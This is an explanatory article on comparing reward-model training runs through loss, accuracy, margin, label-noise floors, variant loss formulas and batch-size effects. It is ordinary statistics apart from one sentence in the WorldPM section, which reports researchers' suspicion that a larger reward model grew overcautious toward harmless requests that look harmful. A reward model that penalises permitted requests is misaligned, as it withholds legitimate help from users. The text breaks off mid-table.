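# Comparing reward models across training runs: what loss, accuracy and margin can and cannot show

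## How a reward model is trained and what a run reports

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score, which should be higher for answers people would prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the methods for turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant. Few people could write down a rule for tone or helpfulness, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers train the reward model on many such choices, then use it to score new answers in place of human judges.

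The scores have two main uses. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model in training) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Developers usually train more than one reward model. They change the data, the size of the network or some other setting, train again, and then have to decide which run was better. The logs contain several numbers for comparing runs, chiefly the loss, the accuracy and the margin, but the best run on one may not be the best on another.

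### From preference pairs to a loss

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt and two answers, and a person or another AI model labels the better answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". The label doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is. Annotators often rate answers on a scale, such as 1 to 5, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), these ratings are usually reduced to chosen and rejected. A pair rated 5 and 2 is then recorded the same way as a pair rated 5 and 4.

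The network usually starts as a language model. The developer adds a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) into one number. The network scores each of the two answers separately, along with the prompt, and only the loss formula combines the two scores.

That formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Suppose answer A has a hidden strength a and answer B a hidden strength b, both positive. The probability that a judge prefers A is A's share of the total:

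P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

With strengths 3 and 1, A wins 75% of the time. Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number, so one writes a = e^r and b = e^s, where r and s are the scores. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − s))) = σ(r − s)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 3 and 1 imply the same preference as scores of 103 and 101.

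Training looks for the weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Write d for the chosen score minus the rejected score. The model gives the label on that pair a probability of σ(d), and the Bradley-Terry loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

loss on one pair = −ln σ(d) = ln(1 + e^(−d))

Lambert points out that the order of operations matters here, because averaging the log-probabilities is different from averaging the probabilities. A model that gives two labels probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has the same average probability as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. But the first model's loss is 0.693 and the second's is 1.204, because the logarithm penalizes a confident mistake heavily.

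If a model scores the two answers equally, then d = 0, σ(0) = 1/2, and the loss is −ln(1/2) = ln 2, about 0.693. This is the chance level of the loss for every dataset, and chance level for accuracy is 50%. The loss can exceed ln 2 even when the model is not systematically wrong. If its scores are pure noise, with d equal to +1 on half the pairs and −1 on the other half, its accuracy is 50% but its loss is (0.313 + 1.313) / 2 = 0.813. A new output layer with random weights produces similar but usually much smaller noise, so a run tends to start slightly above 0.693.

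Ordering a pair correctly can reduce its loss by at most 0.693, from the chance level to zero, while ordering it incorrectly can increase the loss without limit. When d is large and negative, the loss is close to the absolute value of d, so a d of −5 gives a loss of about 5. The average loss over a real dataset does not go to zero, because people disagree and no predictor can foresee every label.

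As d rises, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − σ(d), and this slope determines how hard training pushes on each pair. The rate is 0.12 for a pair with d = 2 and 0.73 for a pair with d = −1, so training pushes about six times as hard on the second pair, which is in the wrong order. It hardly pushes at all on pairs that are already far apart in the right order.

### Training loss and held-out loss

A training program processes the dataset in batches. For each batch, it computes the average loss and changes the weights a little to reduce that loss. Each change is a step, and one pass through all the training data is an epoch. With 64,000 pairs, an epoch takes 8,000 steps at a batch size of 8 pairs and 1,000 steps at a batch size of 64. "Step 1,000" in two logs can therefore refer to very different amounts of data.

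A report should also state whether its batch size counts prompts or pairs of answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so a batch of 8 prompts with nine answers each contains 288 pairs.

The training loss is the loss on these batches during the run. Since the weights change after every step, a figure averaged over ten steps describes ten successive versions of the model, and the developer keeps at most the last one. To measure held-out loss, the developer sets some pairs aside before training and later computes the average loss on them with the weights fixed, so the figure describes a single version of the model.

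Training loss also differs from held-out loss because a model can memorize its training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, illustrates this with addition modulo 5. A lookup table that stores the answers to three sums has zero loss on those sums, and so does the rule of addition, but only the rule gives the answer to a fourth. Held-out loss can therefore distinguish the two when training loss cannot.

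The gap between the training loss and the loss on unseen pairs depends on the number of epochs. During the first epoch, the program computes the loss on each batch before it updates the weights on that batch, so the training loss stays fairly close to what unseen pairs would give, apart from the lag caused by averaging in losses computed with earlier weights. From the second epoch on, the network has already been trained on the same pairs, and the training loss can fall through memorisation alone.

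When many pairs share a prompt, a reward model can overfit even in the first epoch, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones. Lambert writes that InstructGPT's developers saw this when they scattered the comparisons from one prompt through the dataset, so they put all the comparisons from each prompt into the same batch instead.

According to Lambert, developers most often train reward models for one epoch to avoid overfitting. TRL, Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library, defaults to three. The final training loss from a run with TRL's default therefore isn't directly comparable to the loss from a one-epoch run.

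### What the library logs

TRL's documentation page, Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, sets out what the program records. By default it writes a line to the log every 10 steps, with 8 pairs per step on each processor, so on a single processor each line summarises 80 pairs. It reports these quantities:

- Loss: the average loss over the pairs since the last line.
- Accuracy: the share of pairs in which the chosen answer got a higher score than the rejected one. The size of the difference plays no part.
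- Margin: the average of the chosen score minus the rejected score. Pairs in the wrong order enter with a negative sign.
- Minimum, mean and maximum reward: the lowest, average and highest scores the model gave. The mean covers chosen and rejected answers together, as *reward trainer*, a third-party page on the same library, specifies. The minimum and maximum are averages of extremes over the logging interval, so they are not the lowest and highest scores in it, and they shift with the batch size.

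The three reward figures are of little help in choosing between runs, because adding 100 to every score raises all three by 100 without changing the preference probabilities, loss, accuracy or margin. They are useful for spotting a run whose scores are drifting or diverging.

TRL defines these metrics the same way in training and in evaluation, so anyone reading a log has to check which of the two a figure comes from. Evaluation during training is off by default, so with the default settings every figure is a training figure. A developer who wants a held-out loss has to supply a test set and turn evaluation on. NeMo RL, NVIDIA's library for the same job, supports several test sets in one run, and *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* explains how to attach them and give each its own name in the log.

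The logged loss can also include more than the Bradley-Terry loss. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, not their overall level, so TRL offers an extra term, off by default, that pulls the scores towards zero. This term is the square of the two scores' sum, multiplied by a small coefficient for which Hugging Face recommends 0.01. For a pair with scores of 3 and 1, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.127 and the extra term is 0.01 × 4², or 0.16. The total of 0.287 is more than double the Bradley-Terry loss, though the model orders the pair the same way.

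"Margin" has a second meaning. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, in the documentation for version 0.11.2, an older release of the library, describes an optional "margin" column in the dataset that records how strongly the annotators preferred the chosen answer. The program subtracts this number from d before it computes the loss, a technique from Meta's Llama 2. If the annotators rated the answers 5 and 2, the column holds 3, and a pair with d = 2 has a loss of 1.313 instead of 0.127. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. Below, "margin" means the logged average score difference.

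### Two models with almost the same loss

The measures can diverge widely even on four pairs. For example, model P produces score differences of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and model Q produces 10, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1.

| Pair | P: difference | P: loss | Q: difference | Q: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.127 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.313 | −0.1 | 0.744 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | −0.1 | 0.744 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.313 | −0.1 | 0.744 |
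| Average | 0.625 | 0.557 | 2.425 | 0.558 |

The losses differ by about a thousandth. P ranks three of the four pairs correctly (75% accuracy), while Q ranks only one correctly (25%). Yet Q's margin of 2.43 is nearly four times P's 0.625.

P and Q have nearly equal losses because of the shape of the loss function. Q's loss is almost 0.693 below chance on its first pair and only 0.051 above chance on each of the others, where the difference is −0.1. P's loss is 0.566, 0.380 and 0.219 below chance on the three pairs it orders correctly and 0.620 above chance on the fourth. Q's large margin comes entirely from its first pair, and most of that margin barely lowers the loss. A difference of 5 on that pair would have given a loss of 0.560 and a margin of only 1.175.

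A developer who used these models to choose between the two answers to each of the four prompts would get the preferred answer three times with P and once with Q. P is therefore better for this use on these prompts. It may not be better for reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new answers and the size of the scores can matter as well as their order.

Practical guides also differ in the measures they use. Lambert includes one exercise on tracking whether the margin grows during training and another that proposes measuring accuracy on a small held-out set of 50 to 200 examples. NVIDIA gives held-out loss as an example of a metric for saving checkpoints.

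One run can therefore be better than another in at least four ways: it can have a lower held-out loss, a higher accuracy, a larger margin, or a reward model that leads to a better policy. Most developers care most about the last, but it takes by far the most work to measure, because someone has to train or steer a policy with each reward model and then judge the policy's answers. The other three can be measured in a single pass over a test set.

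## The case for held-out loss, and how the dataset sets its value

Held-out loss is a good default for a developer who can compare two runs on only one number. It is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability.

Suppose 75% of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, and a reward model's scores imply that A wins with probability q. Three times in four the label favours A and the loss is −ln q. Otherwise the loss is −ln(1 − q). The expected loss is

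−0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.75/q = 0.25/(1 − q), so the minimum is at q = 0.75, where the expected loss is 0.562. A model that assigns 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.612, and one that assigns 0.9 has 0.655. At 0.99 the expected loss is 1.159, almost all of it from the one label in four that favours B. These models have the same accuracy on this pair because they all score A higher. Their losses differ because loss depends on the size of the score difference, and the most overconfident model has the highest loss. Overconfidence matters in reinforcement learning because the policy can learn to produce the answers that the reward model overrates.

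Loss also changes smoothly. If training changes a pair's score difference from −0.3 to −0.1, the loss on that pair falls from 0.854 to 0.744, while accuracy stays the same until the difference crosses zero. Small improvements therefore show up in loss first. This makes loss the natural measure for scaling laws, formulas fitted to show how performance changes with model size or the amount of data. Many are power laws, in which each doubling of the data reduces the loss by the same proportion.

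### Three verdicts on the same models

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for such laws in reward modelling. They collected about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each pair holds two replies to the same question, and the chosen reply is the one with more net votes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 language models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs for one epoch, in batches of 10,000 pairs. They then measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets, drawn from other sources and sorted into three groups.

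In the three adversarial sets, the rejected answer reads well but has a flaw, such as containing a planted factual error or drifting off topic. Loss on these sets fell as a power law for every model size.

The six objective sets cover code, mathematics, factual knowledge and instruction-following, where someone can check which answer is correct. The 1.5B model did not improve on any of them. The 7B model's loss fell slightly on two sets and rose on harder ones such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the 72B model improved on all six.

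The three subjective sets record preferences from users of the website Chatbot Arena, from trained annotators and from GPT-4. On these sets, the loss soon levelled off or rose, and the 7B and 72B models did about equally well. The 72B model's training loss on the forum pairs kept falling, with a sudden drop after about 12.6 million pairs, so training had not stalled.

A developer who tested an early and a late checkpoint of the 7B model could therefore conclude that the extra data had helped, done nothing or done harm, depending on the test set. On one set of harmlessness judgements, more data lowered the loss of the 1.5B model but raised that of the 72B model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model had become too cautious about harmless requests that look harmful.

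The researchers explain the subjective results partly by style. Early in training, the models' predictions followed answer length more closely than the human labels did, and this dependence weakened with more data and larger models. A model that relies less on length will do worse on a test set whose annotators favour long answers. To check this, they fitted a predictor that combined the score difference with differences in length and formatting. With style controlled, the 72B model did better than the 7B model, except on the GPT-4 labels. More training data still brought no improvement, which they leave as an open question.

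Wang and colleagues also mention noisy annotations as a possible cause. Seeing how much this noise could explain requires separating the loss that comes from the labels from the loss that comes from the model.

### The noise floor

Let p be the true probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers answer A, and q the probability the model assigns. The expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Adding and subtracting the same expression with p inside the logarithms gives

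expected loss = [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] + [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first bracket is the entropy of the label, which measures how unpredictable the label is. This term doesn't contain q, so changing the model can't reduce it. The second bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses the same identity, rearranged, to analyse how an employer can detect poor work by preference annotators.

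Averaged over a test set, the first bracket is the noise floor and the second is the excess loss. The floor belongs to the data. If the label on every pair matches the majority view 75% of the time, the floor is

−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.562

With labels that match 90% of the time, it is 0.325. Suppose Run A has a held-out loss of 0.58 on the first dataset and Run B has 0.45 on the second.

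| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matching the majority view | 75% | 90% |
| Held-out loss | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Noise floor | 0.562 | 0.325 |
| Excess loss | 0.018 | 0.125 |

Run B has the lower loss, but Run A is much nearer its floor. If each model gave the majority answer one fixed probability across all pairs, Run A's loss would correspond to a probability of 66% when the true probability is 75%, and Run B's to 69% when the true probability is 90%.

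Dividing each loss by ln 2 sets chance level to 1 but doesn't make the two datasets comparable. Chance level is ln 2 for every dataset, so the division only converts nats to bits. Run A's loss becomes 0.837 and Run B's 0.649, so Run B still looks better. The floors become 0.811 and 0.469, as far apart as before in relative terms. A more useful figure is the share of the possible improvement over chance that each run achieved: (0.693 − loss) / (0.693 − floor), with loss and floor in nats. This gives 86% for Run A and 66% for Run B, but it requires an estimate of each floor.

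If both runs use the same test set, they have the same floor, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excess losses, even if the floor is unknown. This is the best argument for held-out loss, and it applies only when the pairs and labels are identical.

By the same reasoning, noisy labels can explain a high loss curve in WorldPM but not one that rises as training continues, because the floor of a fixed test set is constant. A rising curve means that the model's probabilities are moving away from the annotators'. A conflict over style or growing overconfidence could cause that.

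Two datasets with the same prompts and answers can have very different loss floors, because the floor also depends on how the labels are chosen. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. In one version, the answer with the higher gold score always won, so the floor was zero on every pair without an exact tie. In another, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model. If two gold scores differ by exactly the noise scale in that model, the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time and the floor on that pair is 0.582.

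*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes reward models trained on comparisons between short clips of video games. Annotators could mark two clips as equal, which the researchers recorded as half a label for each. The lowest possible loss on a tie is ln 2, so the share of ties sets the floor, the lowest possible average loss on the dataset. If 40% of the pairs were ties, the floor would be 0.277. Games in which players rarely score had many ties and therefore high floors.

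In four of the nine games, the reward model's loss stayed fairly close to the floor. In the racing game Enduro it was more than four times the floor, yet the agent trained on that reward model learned to play well. Enduro awards points continuously, so two nearly identical clips could differ by a single point and still get a strict preference label. The model couldn't order many of these pairs, but it learned to recognise crashes, which lost the agent far more points. Most of its excess loss came from distinctions that hardly affected play.

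### How far a developer can estimate the floor

The floors for Runs A and B hold only if all pairs in a dataset are equally hard. Suppose instead that annotators are unanimous on half the pairs and split evenly on the other half. The labels still match the majority view 75% of the time, counting an even split as 50%, but the floor is (0 + 0.693) / 2 = 0.347 instead of 0.562.

The floor is lower because entropy is a concave function of the probability, so uneven uncertainty across pairs reduces the average. With labels that are right 75% of the time, the floor can be anywhere from 0.347, when half the pairs are certain and half are coin flips, to 0.562, when all pairs are alike. For 90%, the range is 0.139 to 0.325. Run A's excess loss could therefore be as high as 0.233. If the first dataset is a mixture of certain pairs and coin flips and the second is uniform, Run B is nearer its floor.

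Developers rarely know how often labels match the majority view, but they can more easily measure how often two annotators agree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives the relation between these two rates. If the two possible labels count as +1 and −1 and their average is μ, two independent annotators disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Agreement of 75% means disagreement of 25%, so μ = 0.707. The probability of the majority label is (1 + μ)/2, or about 85%. If that probability is the same for every pair, the floor on the loss is 0.416. A developer who mistook the agreement rate for the rate of correct labels would put the floor at 0.562, and a model with a loss of 0.45 would seem to beat a perfect predictor.

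An agreement rate is also compatible with a range of loss floors, though a narrower one. Annotators agree on all the certain pairs and on half the coin flips, so the half-and-half dataset has 75% agreement too, with a floor of 0.347. For independent annotators who agree 75% of the time, the floor lies between 0.347 and 0.416.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* also compares how often annotators disagree with each other and how often they contradict their own earlier judgements. Suppose two people disagree on 25% of pairs, and one person asked twice gives different answers on 10%. The 15-point gap reflects lasting differences between people, and the other 10 points reflect inconsistency within each person. An ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so both contribute to its loss floor. A model that also received the annotator's identity could predict some of the lasting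 differences, which would lower its floor.

When each pair has several labels, a developer can estimate the loss floor more directly by computing the entropy of each pair's vote split and averaging over the pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public preference datasets with repeated annotations: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM.

With few labels per pair, however, this estimate is too low. If the true probability is 75% on every pair, two annotators will agree on 62.5% of the pairs, and all of those will appear to have zero entropy. The estimated floor is then 0.260 on average, less than half the true value of 0.562. Three labels per pair give 0.358, and ten give 0.507. A floor that is too low makes the excess loss look too large, so a developer may spend effort trying to reduce loss that no model could eliminate.

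*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how much an estimate of unavoidable error can depend on the estimator. The study concerns emotion labels on text, not preferences, but the statistical problem is the same. Its main dataset has about 3.4 annotators per text. Depending on the estimator, the unavoidable share of one classifier's errors ranged from 38% to 103%, which is impossible at the upper end because a share cannot exceed 100%. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

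Inoshita identifies two more difficulties that apply to preference data. First, observed disagreement mixes real differences of opinion with careless mistakes, so treating all of it as unavoidable sets the floor for a careful annotator's labels too high. Second, using the same labels to estimate the limit and to score the model risks circularity, because chance errors in those labels affect both. Inoshita therefore splits each text's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the limit and one for scoring. If a model still appears to beat the limit by more than sampling error, Inoshita takes this as a sign of a faulty estimate, leaked test labels or a mismatch in how the two figures were computed.

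### How the loss formula changes the number

Two runs with the same data and the same scores can report different losses, because developers modify the Bradley-Terry formula. The table shows the loss on a pair with a chosen score of 2 and a rejected score of 1, and on a pair where the model has no preference because both scores are 1.5.

| Formula | Scores 2 and 1 | Scores 1.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
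| Bradley-Terry loss | 0.313 | 0.693 |
| With a margin term of 1 | 0.693 | 1.313 |
| With a weight of 3 on the pair | 0.940 | 2.079 |
| With reward centring, coefficient 0.01 | 0.403 | 0.783 |
| With label smoothing of 0.05 | 0.363 | 0.693 |
| With an assumed 10% of random answers | 0.345 | 0.693 |

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of Llama 2's loss subtracted a margin from the score difference. The margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". On a dataset with equal numbers of each grade, a model that scored all answers the same would have a loss of 1.80. A developer who took 0.693 as chance level would think this model was doing much worse than guessing.

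The loss formula can even vary within one run. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model, UltraRM, on 749,702 pairs from four datasets. For datasets with numerical ratings, they used the difference in ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the margin term. For datasets with only rankings, they set the term to 0. Changing the proportions of the datasets would therefore change UltraRM's average training loss even if all the model's scores stayed the same.

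The weight in the third row comes from HelpSteer2, which multiplied the loss on each pair by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. Afsharrad and colleagues describe another variant that turns the four grades into soft labels, for example 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The minimum possible loss on a pair then depends on its label, and is 0.199 for a label of 0.95 and 0.647 for one of 0.65. Afsharrad and colleagues consider all these methods ad hoc, because none comes from a model of how people assign grades, and propose learning the thresholds between grades from the data.

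Reward centring adds a term to the loss that pulls the scores towards zero, so the reported loss depends on their overall level. With Hugging Face's recommended coefficient, adding 100 to both scores in the first column would raise this term from 0.09 to 412.

Label smoothing replaces the label "A is better" with a weaker target, such as 95% for A and 5% for B. If ε is the probability given to B, smoothing adds εd to the loss on a pair where A scores d higher than B. At ε = 0.05, the loss falls to a minimum of 0.199 at d = 2.94 and then rises, so a model that correctly prefers A can have a higher loss because it is too confident.

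The Atari researchers made a similar adjustment, but to the prediction instead of the label. They assumed that annotators answered at random 10% of the time and replaced the model's probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. This raises the loss slightly on most correctly ordered pairs and caps the loss on a mistake at about 3.0. For a score difference of −5, the loss drops from 5.01 to 2.88. On a test set with a few confident mistakes, this formula could give a much lower loss than the standard one for an identical model.

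To compare runs that used different formulas, a developer can save the scores on a common test set and recompute the plain Bradley-Terry loss. This puts the reported losses on the same scale, but the formula used in training still affects the scores. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer answer A, and every label carries a margin term of 1. The modified loss is lowest at a score difference of 1.78, which implies an 86% probability that A is preferred. A model that minimises the modified loss therefore has an expected loss of 0.601 under the plain formula, above the lowest possible value of 0.562.

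## What batch size changes in the reported numbers

Batch size does not change the expected loss of a reward model whose weights stay fixed. Suppose a program draws B pairs at random and reports their average loss, (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_B) / B. If each pair has an expected loss of L, the average has an expected value of BL / B, or L. A model with an average loss of 0.60 therefore averages 0.60 in batches of 8 or 512 pairs. The same is true of accuracy and margin, which are also averages over pairs.

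This argument assumes that the loss treats each pair separately, that every pair counts equally, and that the developer compares averages instead of the best value in a log. It also assumes that the weights don't depend on the batch size and that the network gives a text the same score in any batch. Each of these assumptions can fail in real comparisons.

### Losses over groups of answers

Some losses compare more than two answers to a prompt at once. If annotators pick the best of N answers, the Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally: the probability of the chosen answer is its share of the total strength. The loss is

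−ln [e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + … + e^(r_N))]

where r₁ is the score of the chosen answer. A model that scores all N answers equally has a loss of ln N, which is 0.693 for two answers and 1.386 for four. A loss of 0.9 is worse than chance on pairs but much better than chance on groups of four.

Annotators can also rank all K answers, which amounts to choosing the best of K, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on. The chance levels of these choices add up to ln K + ln(K − 1) + … + ln 1, or ln(K!).

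Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, also collected rankings. They split each ranking into all its pairs and divided the summed loss by the number of pairs, which keeps chance level at 0.693 for any number of answers. The same four answers can therefore give four different chance levels:

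| How the loss uses four answers | Loss at chance |
|---|---|
| Average over the six pairs | 0.693 |
| Sum over the six pairs | 4.159 |
| Best of four | 1.386 |
| Full ranking of four | 3.178 |

These figures depend on the number of answers per prompt, which is set separately from the number of prompts in a batch. Batch size does determine the chance-level loss in contrastive learning, a method often used to train models that match images with captions. The other items in the batch usually serve as the wrong answers, so the chance-level loss is 4.16 for a batch of 64 and 6.24 for a batch of 512. For the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, chance level does not depend on batch size, because each answer is compared only with another answer to the same prompt.

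A developer can make the loss depend on the batch by adding a term computed over all the batch's scores. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose one such term, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, which is meant to restrain extreme scores. They found that Bradley-Terry training makes the size of the network's internal states vary increasingly from text to text, and they argue that this variation makes reward models overconfident on unfamiliar prompts and answers.

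Despite the name, the published penalty uses the average score in the batch and not the sum. It is the square of that average, multiplied by a small coefficient. Suppose the average of a pair's two scores has mean m and variance v across the dataset. The batch average then has mean m and variance v/B, so the expected penalty, before the coefficient, is

m² + v/B

The penalty falls as the batch grows, because positive and negative scores cancel more completely in a larger batch. The table gives the expected penalty for m = 0 and v = 4, alongside two variants.

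| Penalty before the coefficient | 8 pairs | 128 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the batch average | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Square of the batch sum | 128 | 2,048 |
| Square of each pair's sum, averaged over pairs | 16 | 16 |

Hong and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs and, in most experiments, a coefficient of 0.001, so here the penalty would add only 0.00003 to the reported loss. A developer who took the name literally and squared the sum would add 2.05, several times the Bradley-Terry loss. The last row is the reward centring described earlier, as in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. The source code of EasyDeL, another training library, averages this term over the pairs, so its expected value does not depend on batch size.

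The paper's formula for the penalty also doesn't match its formula for the gradient, which determines how the penalty pushes the scores. The penalty is written as the square of the batch's average score, and the gradient of that is the same for every answer and proportional to the average. In the published gradient, the push on each answer is proportional to that answer's own score, which would be correct if the penalty were the average of the squared scores. For a batch containing only the scores 10 and −10, the square of the average is 0 and the average of the squares is 100. The researchers' explanation that the method restrains outliers fits the average of the squares, whose expected value doesn't depend on batch size. Anyone reproducing the method has to check which penalty the code uses.

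The reported benefits are moderate. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the regularized reward model's rankings were closer to the gold reward model's on new prompts with answers from new models. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, rose from 0.587 to 0.611. With an 8-billion-parameter model, raising the coefficient from 0 to 0.01 increased accuracy on a benchmark's hardest pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on the easiest from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

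### Averages over pairs, prompts and batches

For InstructGPT's reward model, a batch size of 64 meant 64 prompts, which make 384 pairs if every prompt has four ranked answers, or 2,304 if every prompt has nine. The actual counts were lower because Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties.

Dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight. Averaging over all pairs instead gives more weight to prompts with more answers. Suppose one prompt has 36 pairs with an average loss of 0.70 and another has 6 pairs with an average loss of 0.40. The average per prompt is

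(0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55

and the average per pair is

(36 × 0.70 + 6 × 0.40) / 42 = 0.657

The model and its scores are the same in both calculations. A developer who changed the averaging between two runs would see a difference of 0.107 caused only by that change.

Ties can cause a similar error. If a program drops 6 tied pairs out of 36 but still divides the total loss by 36, a model that scores every answer the same will have a reported loss of 0.578 instead of 0.693, so it will seem to have learned something even though it can't tell the answers apart.

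The same problem arises when a program splits a batch into smaller parts. A large batch often doesn't fit in a processor's memory, so the program uses gradient accumulation, which means it handles the batch in micro-batches and adds up their gradients before it changes the weights. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, averaging the micro-batch losses gives the same result as one large batch if the micro-batches are the same size, but not if their sizes differ. For example, if 8 pairs have an average loss of 0.6 and 2 pairs have an average loss of 1.0, the average of the two micro-batch losses is 0.8, while the average over all ten pairs is 0.68. A program that adds the micro-batch losses without dividing by their number makes a larger error, logging four micro-batches with a loss of 0.6 each as 2.4.

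Gradient accumulation also changes a penalty computed over the batch, even when all the micro-batches are of equal size. If the program squares the average score within each micro-batch, a batch of 128 pairs split into 16 micro-batches has the expected penalty of a batch of 8, which is 0.5 instead of 0.031 in the example above. Two runs with the same configured batch size can therefore use different loss functions.

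A partial last batch can distort a held-out loss too. Suppose a test set has 1,001 pairs, of which 1,000 have an average loss of 0.60 and the last has a loss of 3.0. The true average is 0.602. With a batch size of 8, the program ends up with 125 full batches and one batch containing a single pair. If it averages the 126 batch losses, it reports 0.619. With a batch size of 500, there are only three batches, and it reports

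(0.60 + 0.60 + 3.0) / 3 = 1.40

Hugging Face's TRL library keeps a partial last batch by default. Dropping that batch avoids the error that comes from averaging the mean losses of unequal batches, but it changes the test set. With 1,001 pairs and a batch size of 512, it would discard 489 pairs, almost half the data. Adding up the individual losses and dividing once by the number of pairs avoids both problems.

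### How noise rewards small batches

Even when the averages are correct, a smaller batch makes the logged values noisier. If the losses on single pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over B independent pairs has a standard error of 0.5/√B. The standard error is 0.063 for 64 pairs, 0.022 for 512, and 0.005 for 10,000, the batch size Wang and colleagues chose for WorldPM.

The noise matters most when developers quote the best step of a run. The lowest of 1,000 independent, normally distributed values is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. That gap is about 0.20 when each value averages the loss over 64 pairs, and about 0.07 with 512 pairs. If two reward models both have a true average loss of 0.60, the best logged loss will therefore be near 0.40 for the one with batches of 64 and near 0.53 for the one with batches of 512.

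These figures are approximate. The loss on a single pair cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, so the average loss of a small batch is skewed upwards, and its lowest values are a little less extreme than the normal distribution implies. But a run with small batches takes more steps through the same data, so it has more chances to produce a low value. One pass through 512,000 pairs takes 8,000 steps at a batch size of 64 and 1,000 at a batch size of 512. The lowest of the 8,000 batch losses is about 0.24 below the mean.

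The same problem is more obvious with accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 70% orders all the pairs in a batch of 8 correctly about 6% of the time, so a log of 1,000 such batches will contain roughly 58 with an accuracy of 100%. With 512 pairs per batch, the highest accuracy in 1,000 batches will be around 77%.

The logging interval matters as much as the batch size, because a logged line that averages ten steps of 64 pairs covers 640 pairs and has a standard error of 0.020. To compare two training curves, a developer can average each over the same number of pairs. An average over 6,400 pairs has a standard error of about 0.006, whether it comes from 100 steps of 64 pairs or 12.5 steps of 512, but the 100-step average mixes more versions of the weights.

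The logged minimum and maximum rewards depend on the batch size, even when they are averaged over steps. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 16 scores in a batch of 8 pairs is on average 1.8 above the mean, compared with 2.6 for 64 pairs and 3.2 for 512 pairs. The lowest score is on average equally far below the mean. A developer who increased the batch size from 8 to 512 pairs would see the range of rewards almost double and could wrongly conclude that the model's scores were diverging.

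### How batch size changes the model

Batch size also affects the weights that training produces. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with batches of 2,500 to 40,000 pairs, for 256 steps at each size. Larger batches gave better results throughout the range. They conclude that preference modelling is a hard task that benefits from a more accurate estimate of the loss at each step.

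The results could also be explained more simply by the amount of training data. Each run took 256 steps, so the run with the smallest batches saw 640,000 pairs and the run with the largest saw 10.24 million, 16 times as many. In the same paper, loss on the adversarial test sets fell steadily with more training data at a constant batch size. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more accurate updates from the benefit of more pairs.

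To separate them, one would have to train the small-batch model for longer:

| What stays the same | Batches of 2,500 pairs | Batches of 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 256 steps, 640,000 pairs | 256 steps, 10.24 million pairs |
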